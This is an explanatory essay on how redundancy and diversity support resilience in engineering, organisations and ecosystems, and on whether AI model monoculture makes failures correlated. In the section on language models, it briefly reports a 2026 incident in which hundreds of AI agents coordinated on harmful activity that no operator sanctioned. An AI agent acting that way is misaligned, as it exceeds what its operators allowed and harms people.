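# Diversity, Redundancy and Resilience in Society, and Whether Advanced AI Adds to Them or Takes Them Away

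## The question and the terms it needs

Resilience is a system's ability to absorb a shock, keep its main functions and recover. Ecologists, engineers and social scientists commonly trace it to redundancy, which means having more parts than the job strictly needs, and diversity, which means having parts that differ from one another. Many people and organisations now hand decisions to a small number of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and researchers disagree about whether this makes societies more uniform and fragile or more varied and secure.

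Suppose a thousand households must each judge whether a warning about contaminated water is genuine, and each has a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong for reasons of its own. About fifty will err, and the other 950 can correct them. Now suppose that all thousand follow the answer of the same AI model, which is also wrong 5 percent of the time. Over many warnings, the average number of errors is still fifty, but they all come from the roughly one warning in twenty that the model misjudges, when every household is wrong and none can correct the others. A more accurate model lowers the average, but the households still err all together or not at all. With an error rate of 1 percent, ten households err on average, and the chance that all thousand err together is 1 percent, whereas it would be practically zero if they erred independently.

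### Resilience and the properties behind it

The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two meanings of resilience in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience is how well a system resists disturbance and how quickly it returns to its old state. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system can take before it turns into a different kind of system.

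Holling's example is semi-arid grassland in east and south Africa. Wild herds graze it in intense bursts, which keep a balance between productive grasses that suffer in drought and deep-rooted grasses that survive it. Ranchers who stock cattle at a steady, moderate level remove the bursts, and the productive grasses take over. The land then yields more, and its engineering resilience may be high, until a drought that the old mixture would have survived turns it into shrubland.

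For a society, keeping its functions going usually matters more than restoring the old arrangement. A city that loses a power station but gets electricity to its hospitals from elsewhere has been resilient, even if the station never reopens.

A system can have diversity, redundancy or resilience without having the other two, but writers on the subject often confuse resilience with the properties that are supposed to produce it.

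| Property | Meaning | A system that has it without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | The ability to absorb a shock, keep the main functions and recover | A village's only bridge, a single block of stone, which a flood covers and which carries carts again the next morning |
| Redundancy | More than one component able to do the same job, so that one can fail without the job failing | Two identical pumps in one basement on one electrical circuit; a flood stops both |
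| Diversity | Difference among components, whether in design, behaviour, beliefs or ownership | A small ship's navigator, engineer and cook; none can do another's job, and one bad meal can disable all of them |
| Independent failures | Failures such that one occurring does not change the probability of another | Old Christmas lights wired in series; the identical bulbs burn out at unrelated times, and any one of them darkens the whole string |
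| Modularity | Division into parts with few links between them, so that trouble in one part stays there | Identical flats with fire doors; a kitchen fire stays in one flat, but no flat is a spare for another, and an earthquake wrecks them all |

The flooded pumps are an example of common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for the same reason. A diesel pump on higher ground would have helped, because it reacts differently to the same flood. Ecologists call this difference in reaction "response diversity". *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes it from functional diversity, which widens the range of things a group can do. The ship's crew has functional diversity, but that doesn't protect it. When an additional reviewer repeats the existing reviewers' errors, Tieman and Markou call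 the gain "nominal redundancy".

The bulbs in the Christmas lights are all alike, but they fail separately because they wear out at random. Identical components fail together only when the cause is something they share, such as a design flaw or a location.

In this debate, social diversity means variety of institutions, methods, beliefs and ways of life. This is different from demographic mix, which often brings variety of method but does not measure it. A health ministry can recruit from every region, age group and religion and still train everyone in the same diagnostic routine. A fishing town with a single ethnic group may still contain a cooperative, a few private boat owners and a church with its own relief fund.

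*Culture in the Code* (2026), an anthropological critique of AI, is about social diversity in this sense. It describes a risk that one way of knowing will crowd out other traditions worldwide. It compares this with scientific forestry, where planting a single species raised efficiency at first but later left forests on degraded soil, vulnerable to disease and storms. The comparison shows how early gains could hide such a loss, but it is not evidence that AI has caused one.

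Security means a low chance of catastrophic failure that is hard to reverse, so it is compatible with frequent small failures. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, remark that people miss trains and governments lose elections all the time, and that the important question is whether a failure is recoverable. A system can also have few small failures and little security. Holling recounts that in the 1950s and 1960s, spraying against the spruce budworm, an insect that strips conifers of their needles, preserved the pulp and paper industry of eastern Canada. But it also left partly protected foliage that grew more uniform over larger areas and was exposed to a worse outbreak than the region had ever seen.

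### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A more formal reason to value variety comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist in the field, published the law of requisite variety in 1956. In this law, "variety" means the number of different disturbances that can strike a system, or the number of different responses available to whatever regulates it.

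For example, a climate-control unit may face three kinds of weather and have up to three settings. The cells in the table show the state of the room for each combination of weather and setting.

| Weather | Heating | Off | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | cold | freezing |
| Mild | hot | comfortable | cold |
| Hot | dangerously hot | hot | comfortable |

A unit with all three settings can keep the room comfortable in any weather. A unit that can only heat or switch off can't cool the room in hot weather, so the room will end up in at least two different states. With a unit stuck on one setting, the room will be in a different state for each of the three kinds of weather. In general, if no single response gives the same result for two different disturbances, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

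Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* puts this in logarithms, which turn the division into subtraction, and adds a term for buffering:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of outcomes in the variables that matter, V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) is the variety of responses, and K is the variety that passive protection, such as thick walls, removes without any response. With eight kinds of disturbance (three bits), two responses (one bit) and no passive protection, at least four outcomes (two bits) remain.

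Many writers quote a stronger version, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version because it leaves out the term K. A bacterium, for example, has only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly, yet it copes with a complicated environment of foods and poisons.

Chin and colleagues apply the law to societies. A democracy needs enough ways of correcting its own mistakes, and it loses some of them if elections are too far apart or if nobody can remove a dangerous leader mid-term. They also distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in practice, and hold that only effective variety counts.

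One of their cases is the payments company Klarna, which slowed hiring after its AI assistant handled a reported 2.3 million customer conversations in a month. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Service on unusual cases then got worse, because customers brought a wider range of problems than the company had good responses for, and the chief executive promised to rehire staff.

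Ashby's law concerns the number of different responses available, regardless of who holds them. One flexible controller can satisfy it as well as a thousand narrow ones. The law is therefore a reason for concern if a society's range of responses shrinks, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer many decision-makers to one. The case for many decision-makers depends on the separate argument about independent errors, which the example of the thousand households illustrates.

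### Language models and exact copies

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the software draws one of them, so the same question can get different answers. An agent is an AI system, now usually a language model, that runs in a loop with access to tools. It reads a file or a web page, chooses a step, carries it out and checks the result, often without a person approving each one.

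An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, so anyone with the hardware can download and run it. A closed model runs only on machines operated by its developer or a partner company, and customers use it over a network. Open weights can add variety because users can retrain their copies, and those copies keep working if the developer goes out of business. But because users hold their own copies, a developer who finds a flaw cannot recall them.

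Older tools also spread errors widely. A medical textbook can pass one mistake to a generation of doctors, but they read it at different times, half remember it and mix it with their own experience, so what they take from it still varies somewhat. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, have identical parameters, so they all share the same flaws, and one update can change every hosted copy on the same day.

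Many different tasks have depended on the same spreadsheets and operating systems for decades. Language models extend this dependence to tasks that require judgement. The same model may draft contracts, sort patients by urgency and review a bank's code, so tasks that once failed for unrelated reasons can now fail for the same reason.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes two dangers of wide deployment that tests on a single model cannot reveal. One is monoculture, where a few models dominate and their subtle flaws appear wherever they are used. The other is cascading failure, where agents in connected systems such as financial markets trigger failures in one another.

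Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 Hugging Face hack, named after a site where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had sanctioned, and few refused. Even so, agents with identical parameters can make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou therefore treat the model together with its prompts and sampling settings as the unit to compare, because all of these can affect the output.

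### The argument and its rival

The case for concern has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Spare components protect a system if they fail independently.
2. Difference between components keeps their failures independent.
3. Societies owe much of their resilience to differences among their people and institutions.
4. The deployment of AI reduces those differences.
5. So AI raises the risk of catastrophic failure.

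Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has depended on many peoples and institutions "failing (when they fail) for unrelated reasons". As a handful of similar models, trained on overlapping data, take over more decisions, mistakes that the models share replace the unrelated mistakes of many people.

The claim about spare components is close to a mathematical truth, though partial independence also gives partial protection. The claim that difference keeps failures independent is much looser, because only differences that affect how components respond to the particular shock matter. The Christmas lights fail separately even though they are alike. Things that look different can also fail together. Tieman and Markou report from earlier studies that language models from different companies pick the same wrong answers more often than their individual error rates would predict.

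The claim about societies rests largely on analogy, since nobody can rerun a civilisation with fewer institutions and compare the results. Chin and colleagues draw on ecosystems and financial networks to support it, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) draws on ecosystems, banks and the scientific community.

Whether AI reduces the differences has to be measured. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the effects of AI's spread. The literature review in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) includes work that describes language models as reducing diversity or increasing it, depending on how people deploy them.

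Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion holds only if other things stay equal. An AI system that makes errors more alike may also make them much rarer, or help people recover from them.

The rival argument is that AI makes variety easier to sustain, since a small clinic or a minority-language publisher can now afford software and expertise that only large organisations used to have. AI also makes defence easier, for instance by finding flaws in software before attackers do. Chin and colleagues accept part of this. They cite a study by Randazzo and colleagues (2025) of management consultants working with AI. Consultants who worked jointly with it throughout, or gave it selected subtasks and kept their own judgement, gained skills. Those who handed over both the analysis and the checking worked fast but produced shallow results and learned nothing new. This suggests that AI can widen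 or narrow what people are able to do, depending on how they use it.

Another part of the rival argument is that dispersed power has its own dangers. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which giving the parts of a system more freedom of action also gives them more ways to work against the whole. A delivery company that gives its drivers unlimited discretion becomes more flexible but less certain that the parcels will arrive.

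The danger is greatest where one error is enough for disaster. If a thousand laboratories each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing a dangerous pathogen, the chance of at least one release in a year is about 63 percent. If they all follow one shared procedure that has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of failing everywhere and otherwise works everywhere, the chance of any release in a year is one in a thousand.

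Uniformity is much safer in the laboratories, but it is more dangerous among the households with the water warning, because one correct neighbour can rescue the rest. When each error does separate harm and the harms add up, uniformity doesn't change the expected damage, so the more accurate method is better whether or not everybody shares it.

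## Redundancy: when backups protect and when they do harm

Households that judge a warning independently are safe as a group because unrelated failures rarely all happen together. Engineers rely on the same fact when they install backups. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor gives the example of a car with two brake circuits, either of which can stop the car, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* repeats. If each circuit independently has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100. A third circuit lowers it to 1 in 1,000. In general, if any one of n components can do the job and each fails independently with probability p, then

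P(all fail) = pⁿ

This formula also lets engineers calculate levels of reliability that they could never observe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a safety-critical part of an airliner no more than one failure in a billion hours of use, or about 114,000 years. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that manufacturers avoid having to test for that long by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components. If tests show that a component fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, the probability that two of them both fail should be 0.00000001. But this calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and checking that directly would require the same impossibly long tests.

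### Common causes and the beta-factor model

In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. The ash clogged all four engines, and they stopped. A 747 can fly on one engine, and the industry considered the failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had lost height and left the cloud.

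Reliability engineers often allow for such events with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. The chance that all n components fail is then approximately

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose a plant has three pumps, each of which fails with probability 0.01, and a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three. The probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The probability that all three fail independently is 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. So the plant loses all three pumps about one time in a thousand, a thousand times more often than if all failures were independent (0.01³, or one in a million).

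| Pumps | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

The second pump provides almost all the protection that backups can add, and no number of further pumps can push the risk below βp. Lowering the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would help much more than adding pumps, because all three pumps would then fail together only about once in 10,000. The loss of protection can also be expressed as an effective number, which is how many fully independent components would give the same protection. With a shared fraction of a tenth, the three pumps have an effective number of 1.5.

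Shared causes take many forms. *Redundancy Killers* (1998), an engineering paper, separates outside events that hit both components, such as the ash cloud, from cascades, in which one component's failure brings down the other. Downer gives a 2001 example of a cascade, in which a faulty valve near one engine of an Airbus A330 leaked fuel until both engines stopped. People can also be the shared cause. After several engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011, investigators found that the same maintenance staff had serviced all three and had left the same oil seals off each one.

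Sometimes the shared cause of failure is the design. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance computer shut down because a number was too large for its software. Its identical backup had shut down milliseconds earlier for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. Engineers try to reduce β by making backups differ, for instance by writing several versions of the software or by using separate altimeters based on air pressure, radar and satellite signals.

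### Von Neumann's machines and Landau's agencies

With brakes, one working circuit stops the car whatever the other does. A computer is harder to protect, because when two copies of a calculation disagree, nothing in the machine shows which copy is right. The mathematician John von Neumann, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures published in 1956, proposed running identical machines on the same input and accepting the majority's answer. If each of three machines is wrong with probability η, independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is

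3η² − 2η³

If three machines are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. However, the component that counts the votes can also fail, and the output can't be more reliable than that component. Von Neumann showed that if each voting component errs with a probability of one sixth or more, repeated voting can't keep errors down over a long calculation, and the result drifts towards a coin toss. Voting also makes errors more frequent if the machines are wrong more often than right.

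Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of thousands and spread the voting across the bundle, so that reliability was no longer limited by a single vote-counter. With components that err 0.5 percent of the time, the chance of a malfunction falls from about 3 percent with 1,000 wires to a few in ten billion with 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors, which von Neumann called impractical with the technology of the time. The proof also assumes that malfunctions are independent, though von Neumann wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let them depend on one another and on the state of the network.

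The political scientist Martin Landau applied this reasoning to government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article opens with an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could steer with other parts of the aircraft. Reformers of public administration, by contrast, treated overlap between agencies as waste. They wanted units that were "wholly compatible, precisely connected, fully determined, and, therefore, perfectly reliable", as quoted in Acquisition Talk's blog post *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022). By the blog's calculation, a process with 100 steps and no backups works only 37 percent of the time if each step works 99 percent of the time.

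Landau also argued that redundancy is useful even when nothing breaks down, because an organisation with the minimum number of parts has nothing to compare its results with and so cannot detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's example is the US Defense Department, which by the blog's figures was paying over $400 million on average for a satellite launch until SpaceX's Falcon 9 showed that a launch to low orbit could cost less than $100 million. An exact copy of the existing supplier would not have revealed this, so overlapping organisations also have to differ from each other to expose errors.

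*The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) argues against making efficiency the main aim of management. One of its examples is the carmaker Chrysler, which had eliminated parts inventories at an assembly plant. A strike elsewhere soon idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Landau and Chisholm recommended searching for the failures that could destroy a whole programme and adding backups only against those.

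Landau's examples make a good case for some slack in government, but multiplying failure probabilities works poorly for government agencies. Two agencies that answer to the same minister, hire from the same schools and work from the same intelligence have a large β, meaning that a large share of their failures would come from shared causes.

### Perrow on complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more basic objection after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes systems that are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand it and step in. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in such systems.

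Backups can do harm because they add parts, which creates more possible interactions. In an excerpt on How We Learn Reading Room (2022), Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that redundant components had been the main line of defence in reactors and "also the main source of the failure". At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core.

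A backup also needs something to detect the failure and switch to the backup. When an airliner's engine fails, an electronic supervisor has to detect this, cut the fuel, adjust the rudder and compensate for the lost thrust. Downer points out that manufacturers can't keep adding backups for the supervisor, since each would need its own supervisor. Some of these mechanisms are therefore single points of failure, as von Neumann's vote-counter was. A pilot can do the job instead, but pilots make mistakes under stress. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland 737 shut down the working engine instead of the failing one, and the aircraft crashed.

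These cases show that backups have drawbacks, but not that the drawbacks usually outweigh the benefits. Downer notes that critics of redundancy calculations rarely object to redundancy itself, and airliners depend on it for safety. Perrow's argument undermines confidence in the very small failure probabilities calculated by multiplying those of individual components.

### Sagan on people who know they have backups

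After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

One way redundancy can backfire is common-cause failure, which Sagan calls "common-mode error". An additional guard may be working for the attackers and can defeat the other guards from inside. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, recount that Indian officials deployed more security personnel at Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's residence in 1984, after death threats. Two of her guards assassinated her that October. One was new, but the other was a long-serving favourite, so the expansion was only part of the problem. In one database of thefts by insiders at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards were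 responsible for 41 percent.

Another reason is shirking: people, unlike pumps, may leave the work to somebody else when they know they have a backup. Before the army major Nidal Hasan killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, officers at his previous post had heard him justify suicide bombing. They also knew he would soon move to another base, where he would no longer be their responsibility. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force each thought the other was monitoring Hasan's messages to a suspected terrorist, and neither was.

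Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, which means that people who feel better protected take greater risks. The main example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints had a primary rubber seal and a backup. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the manufacturer warned that cold might stop the primary seal from working. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle exploded.

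This reading of Challenger is disputed. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's ordinary procedures had gradually made the danger seem acceptable. The managers' reliance on the backup is well documented in the passages Farnam Street quotes, but all three explanations could be true, so the case provides little evidence of how often backups encourage recklessness.

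Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but questioned how much. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at about 84 percent, and useless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a 5 percent reduction, it approaches 100 percent and stays there. No public data showed which version was closest to reality.

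Large guard forces also have advantages that Sagan's model left out. They can assign two guards to every critical task, so that no one can act alone. One traitor among five guards may decide a fight against three attackers, but a force of twenty could probably cope with a traitor. Some guards at US plants said they would run from an attack because they felt outnumbered, which suggests that reinforcements could make each of them more effective. Bunn proposed measuring these effects in the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage.

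Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site whose manager keeps hiring guards until the site seems secure. Infiltrators among the guards made the hiring backfire, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause it to backfire. The result depends on the assumption that the capacity to check on guards stays constant as the force grows, so a larger force has a larger share of infiltrators as well as more of them. In the model, the manager could avoid much of the damage by expanding supervision along with the force.

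### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Researchers who study organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents take a more favourable view of redundancy. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts observed US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found that redundancy was one of the main reasons flight decks ran so safely. Remembered Sky's *Part 3*, an account of carrier operations, explains that this redundancy comes partly from duplication, where two units do the same job, and partly from overlap, where their jobs share some tasks. Downer adds that navy navigators share knowledge across the team and keep each person's workload light enough that they can check the others.

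On this view, people who know they have backups may become more careful if their job includes watching their colleagues and they practise it constantly. People, unlike spare components, can also respond to a failure that no designer anticipated. The crew of Apollo 13, for example, got home by rebuilding parts of their damaged spacecraft with what they had on board.

But Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that these findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One difficulty is a lack of practice. A carrier crew launches aircraft every day and can learn from small mistakes, whereas a guard at a nuclear plant may spend an entire career without seeing an attack. The carrier studies show that organisations can overcome shirking, at least where they get frequent feedback.

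### How many backups are best

The benefits and dangers of an extra component fit into one calculation. Suppose that the system fails if all n components fail, each with probability p, but that each component also has a small probability q of causing the disaster by itself. The total risk is roughly

pⁿ + nq

Each added component shrinks the first term and increases the second. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, the best number of components is three.

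| Components | All fail (pⁿ) | One causes the disaster (nq) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.0041 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.00501 |

Another component is worth adding as long as it lowers pⁿ by more than q. More reliable components therefore need fewer backups. If p were 0.01 instead of 0.1, with q unchanged, the best number of components would be two.

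Downer describes the same trade-off with aircraft engines. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, but its engines are so poor that each fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the aircraft would be lost on about 2.8 percent of flights. With four, it would be lost on about 3.9 percent, because the added risk of explosion outweighs the added protection against losing all thrust. Boeing used this kind of analysis, for far more reliable engines, when it gave the 777 two engines.

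In practice q is hard to estimate. Engine makers have long records of explosions, but nobody has a comparable record of guards who turn traitor or of backup systems that start wars. Sagan found that false signals from safety devices and backups in the US missile-warning system had come close to triggering a nuclear war.

### Where one success suffices and where one failure suffices

The two terms in the calculation correspond to two kinds of situation. In one, a single working component is enough, as with brakes, and the danger is that every component fails. Adding independent components rapidly reduces that danger. In the other, any one failure can cause a disaster, as with an exploding engine. The probability of disaster with n components is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to nq when q is small, so the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of components.

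The same organisations can both protect society and endanger it. Suppose ten laboratories work on a vaccine, each with a 20 percent chance of finding it and a 0.1 percent chance of letting the virus escape. The chance that at least one finds the vaccine is 89 percent, and the chance of an escape is 1 percent. Ten more laboratories raise the chance of a vaccine to 99 percent and the chance of an escape to 2 percent. Whether the extra laboratories are worth having depends on how bad an escape would be. The same question arises whenever many actors hold a dangerous technology.

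Nuclear forces are an extreme case. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), excerpted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan explains that American leaders wanted weapons that would always work, even after a devastating attack, and never go off by accident or without authority. Adding missiles helps meet the first demand, but each one is another weapon that could go off by accident or without authority.

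Designers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error by changing how components combine. Suppose a device that shuts down a reactor fails to act in 1 percent of emergencies and has a 1 percent chance per year of acting when it shouldn't. If copies of the device err independently, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Fails to act in an emergency | Acts wrongly in a year |
|---|---|---|
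| One device | 1% | 1% |
| Two devices, either can act | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Two devices, both must agree | about 2% | 0.01% |
| Three devices, two must agree | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

When a system has two devices, letting either one act protects against a failure to act, while requiring both to agree protects against acting wrongly. Von Neumann's majority vote provides most of both protections, but neither in full. Nuclear weapons handlers require at least two people to be present for the same reason a system might require two devices to agree, which is to prevent one from carrying out an unauthorised act alone.

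All the figures in the table assume that errors are independent. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that opened only if two managers worked together. Bunn and Sagan recount that in 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of both managers, who then helped the thieves take £26 million.

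## Diversity as insurance in ecosystems and crops

Northern Bank's rule that two managers must open the vault together failed because the same threat worked on both. Ecologists have spent decades measuring how much protection a group gains when its members react differently to the same event.

In 1999 the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau proposed the insurance hypothesis, which holds that ecosystems with more species function more steadily because species respond differently to the same conditions. Suppose one grass yields 8 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and another grass does the reverse. A field sown half with each yields 5 tonnes every year. In their model, average yield can also rise, because species that suit the current conditions can expand at the expense of the others.

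Few species are such perfect opposites. How much a mixture helps depends on the correlation r between its members, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if their movements are unrelated. If n components each fluctuate with variance σ² (the average squared distance from their mean), and every pair has correlation r, then

Variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The formula comes from adding up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², then dividing by n². Independent components would have a variance of σ²/n, so the correlated group is as steady as a smaller group of independent ones, whose size is the effective number:

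Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten components with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore as steady as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones.

| Components | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If r is positive, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, no matter how many components there are. Shared failures limit the effective number of backup pumps in a similar way. But the pumps' effective number was based on the chance that all of them fail, while this one is based on the size of ordinary fluctuations, so the two numbers can differ for the same group.

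Competition between species usually does not steady an ecosystem, as Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013) showed in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*. Many ecologists had believed it did, since one species gains when its rival declines. In one of their simulations, strong competition pushed the correlation between two species from about zero to −0.74, but it also made each species fluctuate more, so the total varied by 4.3 percent of its average, compared with 2.8 percent without competition. They attribute the steadying effect of diversity mainly to differences in how species respond to the environment.

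### Evidence from grasslands

The best-known field evidence comes from an 11-year study of grassland plots at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. In 1987 and 1988, during the study, the area had its worst drought in 50 years. Tilman and Downing (1994), in *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands*, compared the plots' plant growth before and during the drought. Plots with more species before the drought lost a smaller share of their growth, although each additional species made less difference than the one before.

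The researchers had added different amounts of nitrogen to these 207 plots and had not directly set the number of species. The nitrogen reduced diversity but also changed which species grew there, and critics suggested that the type of plant, rather than the number of species, explained the result. Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, replied that the effect remained after statistical controls for up to 20 other variables, but accepted that a study that did not directly control diversity would always be open to other explanations.

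In *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) reported an experiment that did control it. They randomly assigned 168 plots to grow 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species, drawn from a pool of 18 prairie perennials. They weeded out other plants and weighed samples of the vegetation every August for ten years, during which growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold. Stability, measured as average growth divided by its standard deviation, was about 70 percent higher in plots with 16 species than in plots with one.

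This is a substantial gain, but far less than independent species would give. By the variance formula, 16 equal and independent species would make the total four times as stable (√16), and about three would give a 70 percent gain (√3 ≈ 1.7). Part of the gain came from higher yields, since plots with 16 species had on average 180 percent more plant matter than those with one. The rest came from averaging, and Tilman and colleagues found no sign that species offset one another's losses more strongly in the more diverse plots.

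In 2015, Forest Isbell and colleagues pooled data from 46 grassland experiments. During unusually wet or dry periods, the productivity of plots with one or two species changed by about 50 percent, compared with about 25 percent in plots with 16 to 32 species. A year after these periods, however, diversity had no detectable effect on how well the plots had recovered.

Results vary more among individual drought studies. *Species richness effects on grassland recovery from drought depend on community* cites some in which extra species increased resistance and others in which they made no difference. How long the experiments had run may explain part of this variation. In *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment*, Wagg, Roscher and colleagues (2022) found that the benefit grew as their plots aged, and Tilman and colleagues saw a stronger effect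 in their second five years than in their first.

### Redundancy, response diversity and degeneracy

In 2003 Thomas Elmqvist and colleagues argued that functional redundancy, or having several species that do the same job in an ecosystem, keeps that job getting done only if the species also have response diversity, meaning that they respond differently to environmental change.

Jamaica's coral reefs illustrate the difference. Fish and sea urchins both ate the algae that compete with coral, so while the reefs had both, either could keep the algae down if the other declined. Overfishing removed most of the fish, but the urchins kept grazing because nobody was catching them. In 1983, a disease killed nearly all the urchins, and algae spread over the reefs.

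Biologists use a third term, degeneracy, for parts with different structures that can do the same job in some circumstances and different jobs in others. People keep their balance with their eyes, inner ears and the sensors in their joints, so they can usually stand with their eyes shut. Landau's airliner with the damaged rudder is a mechanical example. Degeneracy takes fewer resources than keeping idle spares, but the substitute may already be in use when an emergency comes.

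Tang, Li and Lu (2026), in *The illusion of functional stability*, tested whether redundancy and response diversity occur together. They took 52 water samples from streams, reservoirs, sewers and treatment plants in a Chinese river basin. They used the microbes' genes to estimate which could do the same jobs, and gene activity to estimate whether those microbes responded alike. Sewage had the most redundancy, more than twice as much as the streams, but its microbes tended to respond together. An index combining the two properties averaged 0.142 in the engineered waters and 0.223 in the natural ones.

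The samples with higher scores also had a more consistent mix of dissolved organic matter. But Tang and colleagues compared places that differed in many other ways, and did not expose the microbes to a controlled shock. Their study supports the idea that redundancy can exist without response diversity more strongly than it supports using the index to predict which communities will survive.

Response diversity can also preserve things people want to get rid of. *The portfolio effect cushions mosquito populations and malaria transmission* applies this reasoning to disease control, where a varied mosquito population can keep spreading malaria after a measure that works against only some of the mosquitoes.

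### Robert May's result

In 1970 Mark Gardner and Ashby, who formulated the law of requisite variety, published computer simulations in which randomly connected systems became less stable as they gained connections. Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, explained the pattern mathematically in 1972. Many ecologists had assumed that a complex food web would absorb disturbances more easily than a simple one, and *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's paper as something of a polemic against that assumption.

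May imagined a community at equilibrium and asked whether it would return there after a small disturbance. Left alone, each species goes back to its usual level at a rate set to 1. Each pair of species interacts with probability C, called the connectance, and the effects are random, with an average of zero and a typical strength of σ. A large community of S species is then almost certainly stable if

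σ√(SC) < 1

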